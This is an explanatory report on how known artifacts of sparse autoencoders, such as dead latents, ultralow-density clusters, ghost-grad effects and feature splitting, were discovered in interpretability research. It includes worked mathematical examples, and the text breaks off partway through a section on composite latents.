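# How known artifacts of sparse autoencoder features were actually discovered

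## What sparse autoencoders do and how a discovery is traced

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that reconstructs a larger network's internal activations using only a few units at a time from a large set. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, train SAEs hoping that each unit will represent one recognisable concept, such as Arabic script or strings of DNA. The technique became popular in 2023. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies of it.

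SAEs also produce artifacts, which are patterns that come from the method rather than the network under study, and SAEs sometimes score well on tests they should fail. A larger training run, a metric that software computes routinely, or a person who thinks to try a particular example can expose such a fault. How past faults were found matters to anyone who wants AI systems to look for the next one.

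### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into lists of numbers called activations. In some layers, each number is the output of one neuron. Reading these neurons one at a time mostly fails to explain the model, though it is the obvious approach. In the small language model that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues studied in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), a single neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron that responds to unrelated things like these is called polysemantic. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* cites an earlier example from vision models, in which Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that single neurons were no easier to interpret than random mixtures of neurons.

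One explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated in small networks. The paper treats a feature as a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in its activation space. A 512-dimensional space can hold only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold many more that are nearly at right angles. A network that uses these extra directions represents more features than it has neurons, and each neuron helps represent several of them.

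In their simplest experiment, they trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was rarely active, the network began to store more of them in overlapping directions, which made them interfere with each other. Five directions spread evenly round a plane are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 on each neighbour. But rarely active features are seldom active at the same time, and a ReLU (a function that sets negative numbers to zero) can filter out small false readings if a negative bias is added first.

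It is still a hypothesis that large language models work this way, and neurons can become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give an example in which one neuron is either on or off, and four mutually exclusive features each predict a different next token. If the neuron fires on only one feature, the model gets that token right and has to guess among three the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires on two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69. Because of this argument and experiments that agreed with it, the team stopped trying to build models with neurons that each respond to one feature and decided to analyze ordinary models after training instead.

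### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

If activations are sums of a few feature directions, we should be able to work out the directions from enough activations. Mathematicians call this dictionary learning, and an SAE is an approximate way to do it that takes little compute. Bricken and colleagues chose it over more powerful algorithms partly because it can handle billions of data points. They also worried that a stronger method might recover features that the model itself cannot access.

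An SAE has two halves. Write x for the activation. The encoder computes a strength f for every latent (a latent is one hidden unit of the SAE):

f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

The decoder then adds up the latents' directions, each multiplied by its strength, to give the reconstruction x̂:

x̂ = Df + b

W and D are matrices, and b and c are lists of constants. Training sets all four. Each column of D is the direction of one latent and has length 1. Training minimises the following loss, averaged over a great many activations:

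L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which increases with the total strength of the active latents. The coefficient λ sets the penalty's weight.

A small example shows what the penalty does. Suppose a layer has three neurons and the SAE has four latents, with directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0.6, 0.8), and b is zero. The activation (2, 3, 4) equals 2 times the first direction plus 5 times the fourth. It also equals 2 times the first plus 3 times the second plus 4 times the third. Neither version has any reconstruction error, so the loss is λ times the sum of the strengths, which is 7 for the first version and 9 for the second. With λ at 0.2, the losses are 1.40 and 1.80, so training favours the version with two latents.

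The loss falls a little further if both strengths drop below their true values. Strengths of 1.9 and 4.9 give the reconstruction (1.9, 2.94, 3.92), with a squared error of 0.02 and a penalty of 1.36, for a total loss of 1.38. Minimizing the loss therefore makes the strengths slightly too low. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe two later designs that try to avoid this shrinkage. A gated SAE chooses which latents fire separately from estimating how strongly they fire, while a TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of latents for each input.

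Any SAE has a dictionary width and an L0. Dictionary width is the number of latents, which is four in the example and many thousands in practice. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. Many papers call the latent itself a feature, which makes it easy to overlook whether the latent has captured one.

The loss measures only how accurate and sparse the reconstruction is, with no term for concepts. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat recovery of the true underlying structure as a separate question that needs its own evidence. Sharkey and colleagues at the AI safety company Conjecture proposed SAEs as an answer to superposition in December 2022, in *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They tested a plain SAE on artificial activations built from twice as many known directions as there were dimensions. It recovered nearly all of the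 directions when λ was within a range spanning almost a factor of ten. When the penalty was too weak, the SAE could still reconstruct the activations well while learning the wrong directions. In a real language model the true directions are unknown, so the same check isn't possible, and when the team moved to a small six-layer model, their diagnostic plots looked too different from the artificial ones to support a conclusion.

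### Probes and automatic explanations

An SAE needs no labels, unlike an older tool, the linear probe. To build a probe for French, a researcher collects activations from text labeled as French or not French, then fits a constant and a weight for each number in the activation, so that the weighted sum plus the constant is positive on French and negative on other text. Alain and Bengio introduced the tool under this name in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016).

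A probe can find only what someone has decided to look for, a limit that Belinkov stresses in his review *Probing Classifiers* (2021). Its accuracy also needs a baseline, since a probe may do well by learning the task from its own training labels. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes Hewitt and Liang's standard remedy, which is to train a second probe on randomised labels and see how much worse it does. A probe's failure is only weak evidence that a property is absent, because the layer may represent it in a form that a weighted sum cannot pick up.

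SAEs have the opposite difficulty, because they produce thousands of unnamed latents, far more than anyone can read. The usual solution is auto-interpretability, which *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata et al., 2023) developed for ordinary neurons. A language model reads samples of text on which a neuron fires and writes a short explanation. A language model then uses only this explanation to predict how strongly the neuron will fire on other text. The explanation's score is the correlation between predicted and actual firing.

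Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied the loop to SAE latents and reported results for the first five in one dictionary. The explanation "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, while "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which is worse than chance. On average, the latents scored higher than neurons and directions chosen by several other methods, though the advantage shrank in later layers.

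The score measures only how well an explanation predicts firing. OpenAI released explanations for all 307,200 neurons of its model GPT-2, but said that the vast majority scored poorly and that even a high-scoring explanation describes only a correlation. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested some of those explanations against stricter criteria and found high error rates even among the most confident ones. The score also depends on the choice of test text. Bricken and colleagues point out that a test using a latent's strongest examples and random text mostly checks whether the explanation distinguishes strong firing from none, so they sampled from the whole range of strengths.

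### The set-up of "Towards Monosemanticity"

Much of the later work on SAE faults builds on experiments that Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published in October 2023. They trained a one-layer transformer (the standard design for language models) on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public text collection. The transformer's main processing block, the MLP, has 512 neurons, and they trained SAEs on about 8 billion of its activations. Dictionary width ranged from 512 latents, one per neuron, to 131,072. Most of their detailed analysis is of one run, A/1, which had 4,096 latents. They also trained a second transformer that differed only in its random seed, to see whether the same latents would appear again.

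The team deliberately chose a one-layer model, which is a very weak language model. It probably has fewer features to find, so small dictionaries that take little compute to train might cover them. Its latents also affect the model's output almost linearly, which makes their effects easy to compute. The team acknowledged that the results may carry over less well to deeper models.

Some latents looked very good. One in A/1 fires mostly on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires and 98% of those on which it fires strongly. The second transformer produced a close match, with a correlation of 0.91. To see how typical this was, one of the team scored a random set of latents and neurons for interpretability on a 14-point scale, without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, with 0 meaning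 that he could not form a hypothesis.

The paper is frank about how little the team had to steer by. Most machine learning projects can watch a single number, such as the error on held-out data. Bricken and colleagues spent considerable time looking for an equivalent and found nothing satisfactory. One candidate measured the total information needed to describe the SAE and the data together, but it could favour runs with hundreds of latents active per token, and it did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed. So they fell back on four guides:

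- manual inspection of whether latents made sense
- feature density, the fraction of tokens on which a latent is active
- reconstruction loss
- toy models with known features

None of the four is a fully reliable signal. Some latents that made no sense at first turned out to be intelligible, and the team did not fully understand what a healthy distribution of densities looks like. They describe themselves as "wandering in the dark" to some extent. When a method has no agreed measure of success, a fault can't show up as a bad score, so somebody has to notice something odd and decide that it is a fault.

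### Four stages and three drivers

Six discoveries of this kind are well enough documented to trace:

- Dead latents do not fire on any of a large number of inputs.
- Feature splitting replaces one latent in a narrow SAE with several more specific ones in a wider SAE.
- Splicing an SAE's reconstruction into the model in place of the real activations makes the model's predictions worse.
- Feature absorption leaves a general latent silent on inputs it should cover, because a more specific latent carries its information there.
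- Auto-interpretability can give good scores to SAEs trained on networks with random weights.
- Simple probes can match or beat SAEs on tasks where SAEs were supposed to help.

Dead features, absorption and splitting are now well enough known that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a general survey of the field, gives each its own heading.

Discoveries rarely happen all at once, so this report divides each history into four stages. First sighting is when somebody records the phenomenon, however they interpret it. Recognition is when somebody treats it as a fault of the method. Explanation is when somebody proposes a reason for it, and confirmation is when somebody runs a test that could have shown that the explanation was wrong or that the fault wasn't real. These stages can be years apart and may involve different people.

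Each stage of a discovery depends on one or more of three drivers: scale, automated tooling and targeted human insight. All SAE research uses computers, software and people, so a driver counts only if the stage could not have succeeded without it. Scale counts if a smaller run, or fewer runs, would not have shown the effect. Tooling counts if a metric or pipeline that runs unattended revealed the effect, and insight counts if the stage depended on a person's choice of question, control or example.

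Shrinkage, which is not among the six, shows how this works. In a retrospective comment on the interim report, one of its authors listed among the unsolved problems of SAEs that the L1 penalty should make them undershoot the correct strengths, and mentioned that people had already observed this in private correspondence. The comment counts as recognition, since the first sighting came earlier and left no public trace. A reader replied that he had thought L1 penalties were exactly right for the job, then gave a two-line explanation of the problem. If a single latent has to reconstruct the number 2, and the loss is the squared error plus the guess itself, the loss is lowest when the guess is 3/2. That step used no run or pipeline, so its driver was insight. The exchange contains no confirmation, which would have needed measurements on trained SAEs.

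### What the record leaves out

The example also shows why published papers are not enough to trace a discovery. They present results in logical order and seldom record who noticed what, or after how many false starts. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that the parts of their training recipe were added at different times and can interact, so they justify them with intuition and anecdote rather than rigorous comparisons. They say this in an appendix, where papers often include findings that did not fit the main story.

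Contribution statements help identify who made a discovery. The one by Bills and colleagues credits Nick Cammarata with the idea of having GPT-4 explain neurons, and Leo Gao with first noticing that the explanations were too broad. Forum comments also record mistakes. The same retrospective calls it "pretty silly" to have divided the L1 penalty by the number of latents, which weakened the penalty for wider dictionaries when they needed a stronger one. It credits Logan Smith with spotting the error while he worked on the paper by Cunningham and colleagues. Successive versions are useful too, because that paper grew out of a series of interim reports written while its authors were still forming their views.

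These sources have weaknesses. The credit to Smith is qualified with "if I recall correctly". Contribution statements record who did something but don't show that nobody else would have done it, and most failed attempts leave no record. Any judgment about what was necessary for a discovery is therefore an inference. That inference is strongest when the record shows that a team had the same runs and metrics but missed the fault.

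## Latents that never fire

Dead latents are the easiest of the six faults to detect, because a program only has to count how often each latent fires. But in some runs this count missed most of the problem, and one researcher drew the wrong conclusion about its cause from a sensible control.

Latents die because of the ReLU in the encoder. When the sum going into the ReLU is negative, the latent's strength is zero, and a small change to its weights leaves it at zero. Training adjusts each weight according to how a small change would affect the loss, so inputs on which a latent doesn't fire don't change its weights. If it doesn't fire on any input, its own weights stop changing and ordinary training is unlikely to revive it. The L1 penalty makes latents more likely to die because it weakens every latent that fires, and the reconstruction loss doesn't counteract this when a latent's direction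 does not yet help the reconstruction.

An indirect sign of the problem appeared in work that followed Conjecture's interim report of December 2022. Robert Huben, who replicated part of that report, measured how closely latents in one dictionary matched latents in another, and his scores fell into two groups. Bricken and colleagues later suspected that this was partly because some latents were useful and others almost never fired. In their own October 2023 paper, they described dead latents directly and found more of them when the learning rate was too high, the batches were too small, the data was repetitive or training went on too long. A simple counter was enough to detect dead latents, so tooling led to the first sighting.

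### The feature density histogram

A feature density histogram shows the fraction of tokens in a large text sample on which each latent in an SAE fires, plotted on a base-10 logarithmic scale. A latent that fires on one token in 1,000 appears at −3, and one that fires on one token in 10 million appears at −7. On a linear scale, both would be too close to zero to tell apart.

Bricken and colleagues plotted histograms of how often each latent fired, and many had two humps. In a run called A/16, one hump lay around one token in 100,000 and the other around one in 10 million. Almost all the latents in the first hump made sense to the team, but almost none in the second did. They named the second hump the "ultralow density cluster". Ideally, every latent would be either meaningful or completely dead, and most of the latents in this cluster were neither.

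A count of dead latents misses this cluster. A latent that fires on one token in 10 million will fire about ten times in a sample of 100 million tokens, so it counts as alive. In A/1, the run the team studied most closely, 168 of the 4,096 latents never fired on 100 million examples. Another 292 fired on fewer than one in a million and had other odd properties. The dead latents made up 4% of the dictionary, and the two groups together made up 11%. The team left both groups out of its later analyses, including the interpretability scores.

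With longer training, more of the ultralow latents died, so the team considered them dead in practice. In wide dictionaries with a strong L1 penalty, the two humps overlapped, but the team could still separate them by also measuring each latent's bias and the dot product of its encoder and decoder vectors.

Bricken and colleagues already thought that the cluster came from SAE training rather than from the transformer, though they could not say how. They therefore recognized it as an artifact in the same paper that first showed it clearly. This required tools, because nobody can track the densities of thousands of latents by hand, and insight, because someone had to read the latents in the lower-density hump to learn that they were useless. It did not require scale, since the two humps were perfectly separate in many small preliminary experiments.

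### Resampling

The same paper introduced a remedy, which its contribution statement credits to Trenton Bricken and Adly Templeton. The procedure, called resampling, gives dead latents a fresh start on inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly:

1. At training steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, find every latent that has not fired in the previous 12,500 steps.
2. Compute the SAE's loss on 819,200 randomly chosen inputs.
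3. Give each input a probability of selection proportional to the square of its loss, so that an input with three times the loss of another is nine times as likely to come up.
4. For each dead latent, draw one input with these probabilities, scale it to length 1 and make it the latent's decoder direction.
5. Use the same input as the latent's encoder vector, but scale it to a fifth of the average length of the live latents' encoder vectors. Set the latent's encoder bias to zero.
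6. Clear the optimizer's stored history for every number that has changed.

The short encoder vector in step 5 makes the revived latent fire only weakly at first, and only on inputs similar to the one it came from, so it disturbs the rest of the SAE less. Resampling gave a lower loss and more interpretable latents than leaving dead latents alone or restarting them with ordinary random weights. It also caused sudden jumps in the loss, and training diverged if the team resampled too often.

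Like the plain count, step 1 misses latents that fire very rarely. Each training step used 8,192 activations, so 12,500 steps cover about 102 million. A latent that fires once in 10 million tokens would fire about ten times in that window and so would not be resampled.

### A direction that came back in every run

Neel Nanda, an outside researcher whom Anthropic had invited to comment, soon trained his own SAE and published the results as *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023). His SAE had 16,384 latents and was trained on a different one-layer model with 2,048 neurons. Training took about 12 hours on a single graphics card.

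Nanda's first few attempts had too strong an L1 penalty, and almost every latent died. The run he analyzed had no dead latents, but about 60% of its latents, close to 10,000, formed a separate hump at the low end of the density histogram. He classed latents as rare if they fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, a much looser threshold than the one in a million that Bricken and colleagues used for A/1, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. Still, the histogram clearly had two humps. Removing the rare latents reduced the share of the MLP layer's contribution that the SAE preserved only from 92% to 91%.

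Nanda then compared the encoder vectors of the rare latents using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Of these encoder vectors, 97.5% had a similarity above 0.95 with the group's average. Two random directions in a space of 2,048 dimensions would usually score within a few hundredths of zero. On one input, 95% of the rare latents fired together. But their decoder vectors pointed in many different directions.

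Nanda trained a second SAE with a different random seed to test whether the shared direction was an accident of training. The average encoder direction of its rare latents had a similarity of 0.96 with the average from the first SAE. He concluded that the direction was probably a property of the model and not just an artifact of the SAE.

He could not work out what the shared direction meant. The texts on which it fired most strongly had no clear pattern, it was spread over many neurons, and it did not match the layer's average activation. He also tried to remove the cluster by training an SAE whose weights had to be orthogonal to the shared direction, but a new cluster formed whose latents shared a different direction.

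A reader of the post suggested that the rare latents were still dying. A latent's weights change only when it fires, so it dies more slowly as it fires less often. The reader also suggested why such latents might look alike. If a latent does nothing useful, training pushes it to fire as little as possible by finding an encoder vector w that minimizes the average of ReLU(w·x + b) over the data, where b is the latent's bias. If b matters little, training solves the same problem for every dying latent and should arrive at roughly the same w. Their firing would have no readable pattern, because w serves only to suppress firing. If training is kept from using that w, it may find another nearly as good, which would account for the new cluster in Nanda's experiment.

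The reader checked this idea against existing data. In plots that Bricken and colleagues had published, the dot product of a latent's encoder and decoder vectors was close to 1 for useful latents and scattered around zero for ultralow ones. Nanda's SAE had the same pattern, but its rare latents did not have the large negative biases that the reader expected. If the idea were right, rare latents should also have become steadily rarer, but Nanda had seen his fire more often late in training. Nanda still found the argument persuasive, though the agreement between seeds seemed to him the strangest result and a reason to doubt that the direction was only an artifact.

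Templeton, Joshua Batson and Tom Henighan offered a more specific explanation in the February issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a series of informal research notes. They found that the ultralow latents have almost all their encoder weight on a small number of neurons that are weakly active across the whole dataset. Other latents have similar weights on those neurons but also have large weights elsewhere. They hypothesized that the ultralow latents had never learned a useful decoder direction, so training pushed each one down whenever it fired, which over time drove its weights on all the other neurons towards zero.

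The pre-encoder bias explains why the remaining weights line up. The encoder subtracts this list of constants, b, from the activations before it applies its weights and adds the bias c. Suppose a weakly active neuron stays near 0.1 and its entry in b is 0.3. The encoder then receives about −0.2 from that neuron on every token. If a latent has a weight of 2 on the neuron, this has about the same effect as lowering the latent's own bias c by 0.4. When training pushes a latent to fire less, it can therefore adjust the weights on such neurons as well as lower c. Every latent receives the same nearly constant inputs from these neurons, so the weights of all the dying latents get pushed in the same direction, while no similar effect aligns their decoder vectors.

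This also accounts for the agreement between seeds. Nanda's second seed changed the SAE's starting weights, but both SAEs trained on the same transformer with the same recipe, so the weakly active neurons and the pressure on useless latents were the same both times. The direction contained information about which of the transformer's neurons are always slightly active, but it did not represent a concept that the transformer uses. Agreement across seeds rules out an accident of the starting weights, but not an artifact that the training method produces every time.

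A better control would have kept the transformer and changed the SAE recipe, for example by removing the pre-encoder bias. Nanda's attempt to block the shared direction was closer to this than his second seed was. Blocking the direction did not remove the cluster, as it should have if the SAE had been picking up one real feature.

Templeton, Batson and Henighan presented their explanation as a possible one and confirmed some of its implications on larger models. By April, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) described a new training recipe without the pre-encoder bias. The team said the old recipe had often produced many dead or nearly identical latents in wide dictionaries. That fits the explanation, but the new recipe also changed several other things, so it did not isolate the effect of removing the bias.

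The explanation came from insight. Nanda's run was small, and the reader's argument used only published plots and a trained SAE that anyone could download. The February account came from asking which neurons the shared direction pointed to. Automated tooling would have found the agreement between seeds just as easily as Nanda did, and a program that kept whatever replicated would have made the same mistake.

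### Ghost grads

Meanwhile, Anthropic had replaced resampling with a method called ghost grads, which Adam Jermyn and Templeton described in the January 2024 issue of its *Circuits Updates*. Resampling restarts dead latents a few times during training, whereas ghost grads add a term to the loss that continually pushes them to fire again.

At each training step, the program computes the reconstruction as usual and records the remaining error. It then runs the SAE again with only the latents that have not fired for 2 million tokens, and replaces the ReLU with an exponential function. An exponential is always positive and rising, so even a latent with a very negative input to this function produces some output and gets a gradient. The program scales this output to half the length of the remaining error and measures the distance between the two. It then rescales that distance to match the ordinary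 reconstruction loss and adds it to the total loss. Because the output starts too short, training tends to increase it, which pushes the dead latents towards firing on whatever the live ones reconstruct badly.

Ghost grads left very few dead latents and often none. SAEs trained this way performed at least as well as SAEs trained with resampling that had the same number of live latents. The method roughly doubled the compute needed for training, but Jermyn and Templeton thought this was often worthwhile, since more than half the latents in a very large SAE could die even with resampling.

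A month later, in the February issue, Tom Conerly reported that a bug had marked every latent as dead for the first part of training, so the extra term had acted on all of them. Fixing the bug made the training loss worse. Ghost grads are supposed to help by reviving dead latents, but they had also helped when they acted on latents that had not died, so something else must have contributed to the benefit. Conerly said that the team did not have a great understanding of why or when the method worked. He added that it had been a big improvement on one-layer models but had made little difference in initial experiments on larger ones.

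In the March 2024 issue of *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic's team withdrew its support for several earlier improvements because they no longer made a meaningful difference after bug fixes and other changes to training. The January and February notes on ghost grads now direct readers to the March issue. By April the team was using neither ghost grads nor resampling, because fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training.

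The April recipe let the lengths of the decoder vectors vary and included those lengths in the sparsity penalty, which the team considered its most important change. Each latent's encoder vector started out parallel to its decoder vector. The penalty rose from zero to full strength over the first 5% of training, so latents had some time to find a useful direction before it pushed their activations toward zero. The team chose these settings mainly by comparing training losses across many runs and did not test every one separately, so it is unclear which ones kept the latents alive.

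### What larger dictionaries revealed

The success did not last. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, May 2024) reported on three SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. About 2% of latents were dead in the SAE with 1 million latents, 35% in the one with 4 million and 65% in the one with 34 million. The April note had said that dictionaries could grow to several million latents without issues, but its detailed results were for small models and dictionaries of 131,072 latents.

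A month later, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) reported much lower rates at OpenAI. Only 7% of latents were dead in an SAE with 16 million latents trained on GPT-4. The team used a TopK SAE, which needs no L1 penalty, but that alone did not solve the problem. In tests with 2 million latents on the much smaller GPT-2, up to 90% died when the team took no preventive measures.

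Two measures accounted for most of the reduction in dead latents. The first was to start each encoder vector parallel to its decoder vector, as Anthropic had also done. The second was an auxiliary loss similar to ghost grads. The program marks a latent as dead after about 10 million tokens without firing. On each input, it computes the error left by the live latents, e = x − x̂, and uses the dead latents with the highest sums, usually 512, to produce a reconstruction ê of that error. It then adds ‖e − ê‖² to the main loss, multiplied by a small number such as 1/32. Because this step reuses work the encoder has already done, it adds only about 10% to the computation, whereas ghost grads double it.

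| SAE | Dictionary width | Tokens without firing that count as dead | Dead latents | Live latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A/1, one-layer model (Bricken and colleagues) | 4,096 | 100 million | 4% | 3,928 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet (Templeton and colleagues) | 1 million | 10 million | 2% | 1 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet (Templeton and colleagues) | 4 million | 10 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet (Templeton and colleagues) | 34 million | 10 million | 65% | 12 million |
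| GPT-4 (Gao and colleagues) | 16 million | 10 million | 7% | 15 million |

The last column shows how much dead latents reduced the usable size of each dictionary. Anthropic's largest dictionary was eight times as wide as its middle one but had only about four times as many live latents. OpenAI's dictionary was half as wide as Anthropic's largest but had more live latents. The two companies studied different models with different kinds of SAE, so the gap can't all be attributed to the auxiliary loss. The ordinary ReLU SAEs that Gao and colleagues trained for comparison, with resampling or a gradually increasing penalty, also had few dead latents.

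The share of latents counted as dead also depends on how many tokens are tested. A latent that fires at random on one token in 10 million has a 37% chance of never firing in a sample of 10 million tokens. Over 100 million tokens, the chance is about one in 22,000. A 10-million-token test therefore counts some of an ultralow cluster as dead and the rest as alive, and readers cannot tell from the published percentages how many live latents are nearly useless. An SAE with few dead latents may also still miss much of the model. When Gao and colleagues put their SAE's reconstructions into GPT-4, its predictions were only as good as those of a model trained with 10% of the computing power.

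Smaller experiments had already shown that latents die and that wider dictionaries have more dead ones. But only large runs could reveal that a training recipe that left less than 1% of latents dead in April would leave most of a 34-million-latent dictionary unused in May. Those runs added no new explanation for why the latents died.

### Dead latents in 2025 and 2026

Dead latents remain a problem, though how often they occur depends heavily on the SAE and its settings. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) tests recent designs on artificial data with known features. Two of them are BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active latents across a batch instead of the number for each input, and Matryoshka SAEs, which train small dictionaries nested inside larger ones. Both had more dead latents when only about 15 latents were active per input, and the Matryoshka SAEs had the most. Training already included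 an auxiliary loss to revive dead latents, but adapting this loss to the nested dictionaries reduced the number of dead latents and improved the SAEs.

These results suggest that the usual remedies work less well when an SAE has to be very sparse, but they do not give a typical rate of dead latents for SAEs trained on language models. Many of the latents that *SynthSAEBench* counted as dead still fired, but very rarely. The paper interprets this as a sign that training had settled on a poor solution. Bricken and colleagues also had trouble classifying rarely firing latents in 2023, when their test counted nearly silent ones as live.

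## Features that split as the dictionary grows

Widening a dictionary also splits some of the latents that stay alive into more specific ones. Bricken and colleagues named this "feature splitting" in October 2023 and took it as an encouraging sign. Four months later, another researcher argued that the same observations were evidence of a flaw in the sparsity penalty. Researchers accept that latents split, but they still disagree about what it means.

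### Two apparent bugs

Bricken and colleagues describe two oddities that at first looked like errors in their method. In their narrowest dictionaries, many latents fired on a single token, and apparently on every instance of it. One fired on the token "P" at the start of words such as "Pattern". A transformer can learn which tokens tend to follow "P" without using its MLP, so there was no obvious reason for MLP capacity to be used for this. Logan Smith had recently reported many single-token latents in another model.

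In A/1, the run with 4,096 latents, three latents fired on base64, which encodes binary data as text using letters, digits and two symbols. This was odd because one latent should have been enough if each represented one concept.

Comparing dictionaries of different widths explained both the "P" latent and the three base64 latents. In wider dictionaries, the single "P" latent split into various latents that fired on "P" in different contexts and favoured different next tokens. The transformer was using its MLP to distinguish these contexts, but the narrow dictionary had too few latents to represent them separately. The three base64 latents were an intermediate stage of the same process. The dictionary with 512 latents had one base64 latent, the one with 4,096 had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

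### What the three base64 latents do

The single base64 latent in the 512-latent dictionary seems to fire on every token of a base64 string. The three latents in A/1 together cover roughly the same tokens. Two of them are fairly easy to describe, since one fires more on letters and the other more on digits. These two have almost the same effect on next-token predictions, except that the digit latent makes another digit much less likely.

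This difference arises because the tokenizer merges neighbouring digits, so "89" becomes one token rather than "8" followed by "9". The character after a single-digit token is therefore not a digit, even in a random string.

The third latent had no obvious rule. The clue was a token it responded to particularly strongly, ICAgICAg, which someone on the team recognised as six spaces encoded in base64. Each base64 character stands for six bits. In ASCII, the standard code for English characters, a space is the byte 00100000. Three spaces make 24 bits, which divide into 001000, 000010, 000000 and 100000, or 8, 2, 0 and 32. Base64 writes these numbers as I, C, A and g.

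This suggested that the latent fires on base64 strings that encode readable text. To check, the team decoded the examples on which each of the three latents fired most strongly. Base64 decodes only in groups of four characters, and an excerpt can start in the middle of a group, so they chose the substring of each example that decoded to the most printable characters. The third latent's examples contained substrings that decoded to ASCII text, while none of the top examples for the letter and digit latents did. Choosing the best substring makes a chance match more likely, but the team did the same for all three latents, so the other two served as controls.

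The contribution statement credits Josh Batson, Adam Jermyn and Chris Olah with the analysis of splitting, but doesn't record which of them recognised that the token decoded to six spaces. Software had collected the examples, but explaining them took someone who knew or guessed that the token might decode to something. It also took training dictionaries of several widths, because the relation between the latents doesn't appear in only one. These runs were small by later standards, and the base64 split was already visible at 4,096 latents.

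### A map and a graph of related latents

The team compared runs with the same L1 coefficient but different widths to see whether the base64 case was typical. Shan Carter plotted the decoder directions from the three narrowest runs in two dimensions using UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points close together. The base64 latents formed a tight cluster, as did the Arabic script latents and many others. Latents with related meanings therefore had similar directions.

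The map does not show which broad latent gave rise to which specific ones, so the team built a graph from the latents' firing. For each pair, they computed the cosine similarity of the two latents' firing strengths twice, once over the tokens where the first fired and once over the tokens where the second fired, and kept the higher value. Suppose a broad latent fires on 100 tokens and a specific one fires on four of them, both always at strength 1. The similarity is 0.2 over the broad latent's tokens but 1 over the specific latent's, so keeping the higher value preserves the link. The team connected pairs that scored above about 0.4, a threshold they chose to keep the graph small enough to draw while still showing much of the splitting.

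In one part of the graph, three latents for technical writing in the 512-latent dictionary led to much more specific ones in wider dictionaries. A latent for "the" in mathematical prose made next words such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely. Related latents in the 16,384-latent dictionary included one for machine learning, which made "dataset" and "classifier" more likely, and one for abstract algebra and topology, which did the same for "quotient" and "subgroup". Latents from one width could both split and merge to form those at the next, so the graph was not a simple tree.

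The graph also missed the specific "P" latents, which the team found by manual inspection. A program that defined splitting by the graph's similarity measure would therefore have missed one of the two cases that first made splitting interesting. The tools showed how widespread the pattern was, but people had to read individual latents to find out what it consisted of.

### Why splitting looked like good news

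Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an idealised set of "true features" that dictionary learning would return if the dictionary were wide enough. In their account, many of these features form groups with similar meanings and similar effects on the model's predictions, so the model stores the features in each group in nearly the same direction. A narrow dictionary has one latent for a whole group, while a wider one has separate latents for its members.

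If this is right, researchers do not need to know the correct number of features before training, because a dictionary that is too narrow still summarizes what the model represents. They can start with a coarse dictionary and move to a finer one where they need more detail, as the team had done with base64. Both apparent bugs would also be expected results.

Still, the team had not expected to find so many latents for one common word in different contexts. One of their wider dictionaries had more than a hundred that responded mainly to "the". They thought the transformer itself might represent "the in physics" as one feature, or it might represent "the" and "physics" separately, with the SAE joining them because the L1 penalty pushed it too far towards sparsity.

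They thought the first explanation was likely to hold to some extent, because combined features can help a model predict the next token. If "the" and "physics" are separate features, their effects on the next token add up. The model can make words that follow "the" more likely and make physics words more likely, but it needs a combined feature to give an extra boost to words that are likely only when both conditions hold. This explains why a model might learn combined features, but it doesn't show that the ones in the dictionary came from the model.

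In the paper that introduced feature splitting, the team raised the possibility that it was an artifact but gave more weight to another explanation. They already had all the runs, the map and the graph. More data of the same kind would not have settled the matter, because both explanations predicted the same results.

### The case for composite latents

Demian Till developed this suspicion into a full argument in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* (February 2024). Till claimed that an SAE can lower its loss by learning a common combination of features instead of the features themselves.

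Suppose a model represents two concepts as directions at right angles, and the concepts often occur together with strengths 3 and 4. Two latents, one for each concept, reconstruct this combination perfectly with a total strength of 7. A single latent with direction (0.6, 0.8) also reconstructs it perfectly, but at strength 5, since √(3² + 4²) = 5. If λ is 0.2, using the single latent lowers the L1 penalty from 1.4 to 1.0.

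The SAE also has to keep the separate latents inactive when the composite fires, or the composite won't reduce the sparsity penalty. It can do this by giving each separate latent a negative weight on the other concept. The composite latent can multiply the first concept's strength by 5/3 and the second's by 5/4, then subtract 5, which gives 5 when both concepts are present and 0 when only one is.

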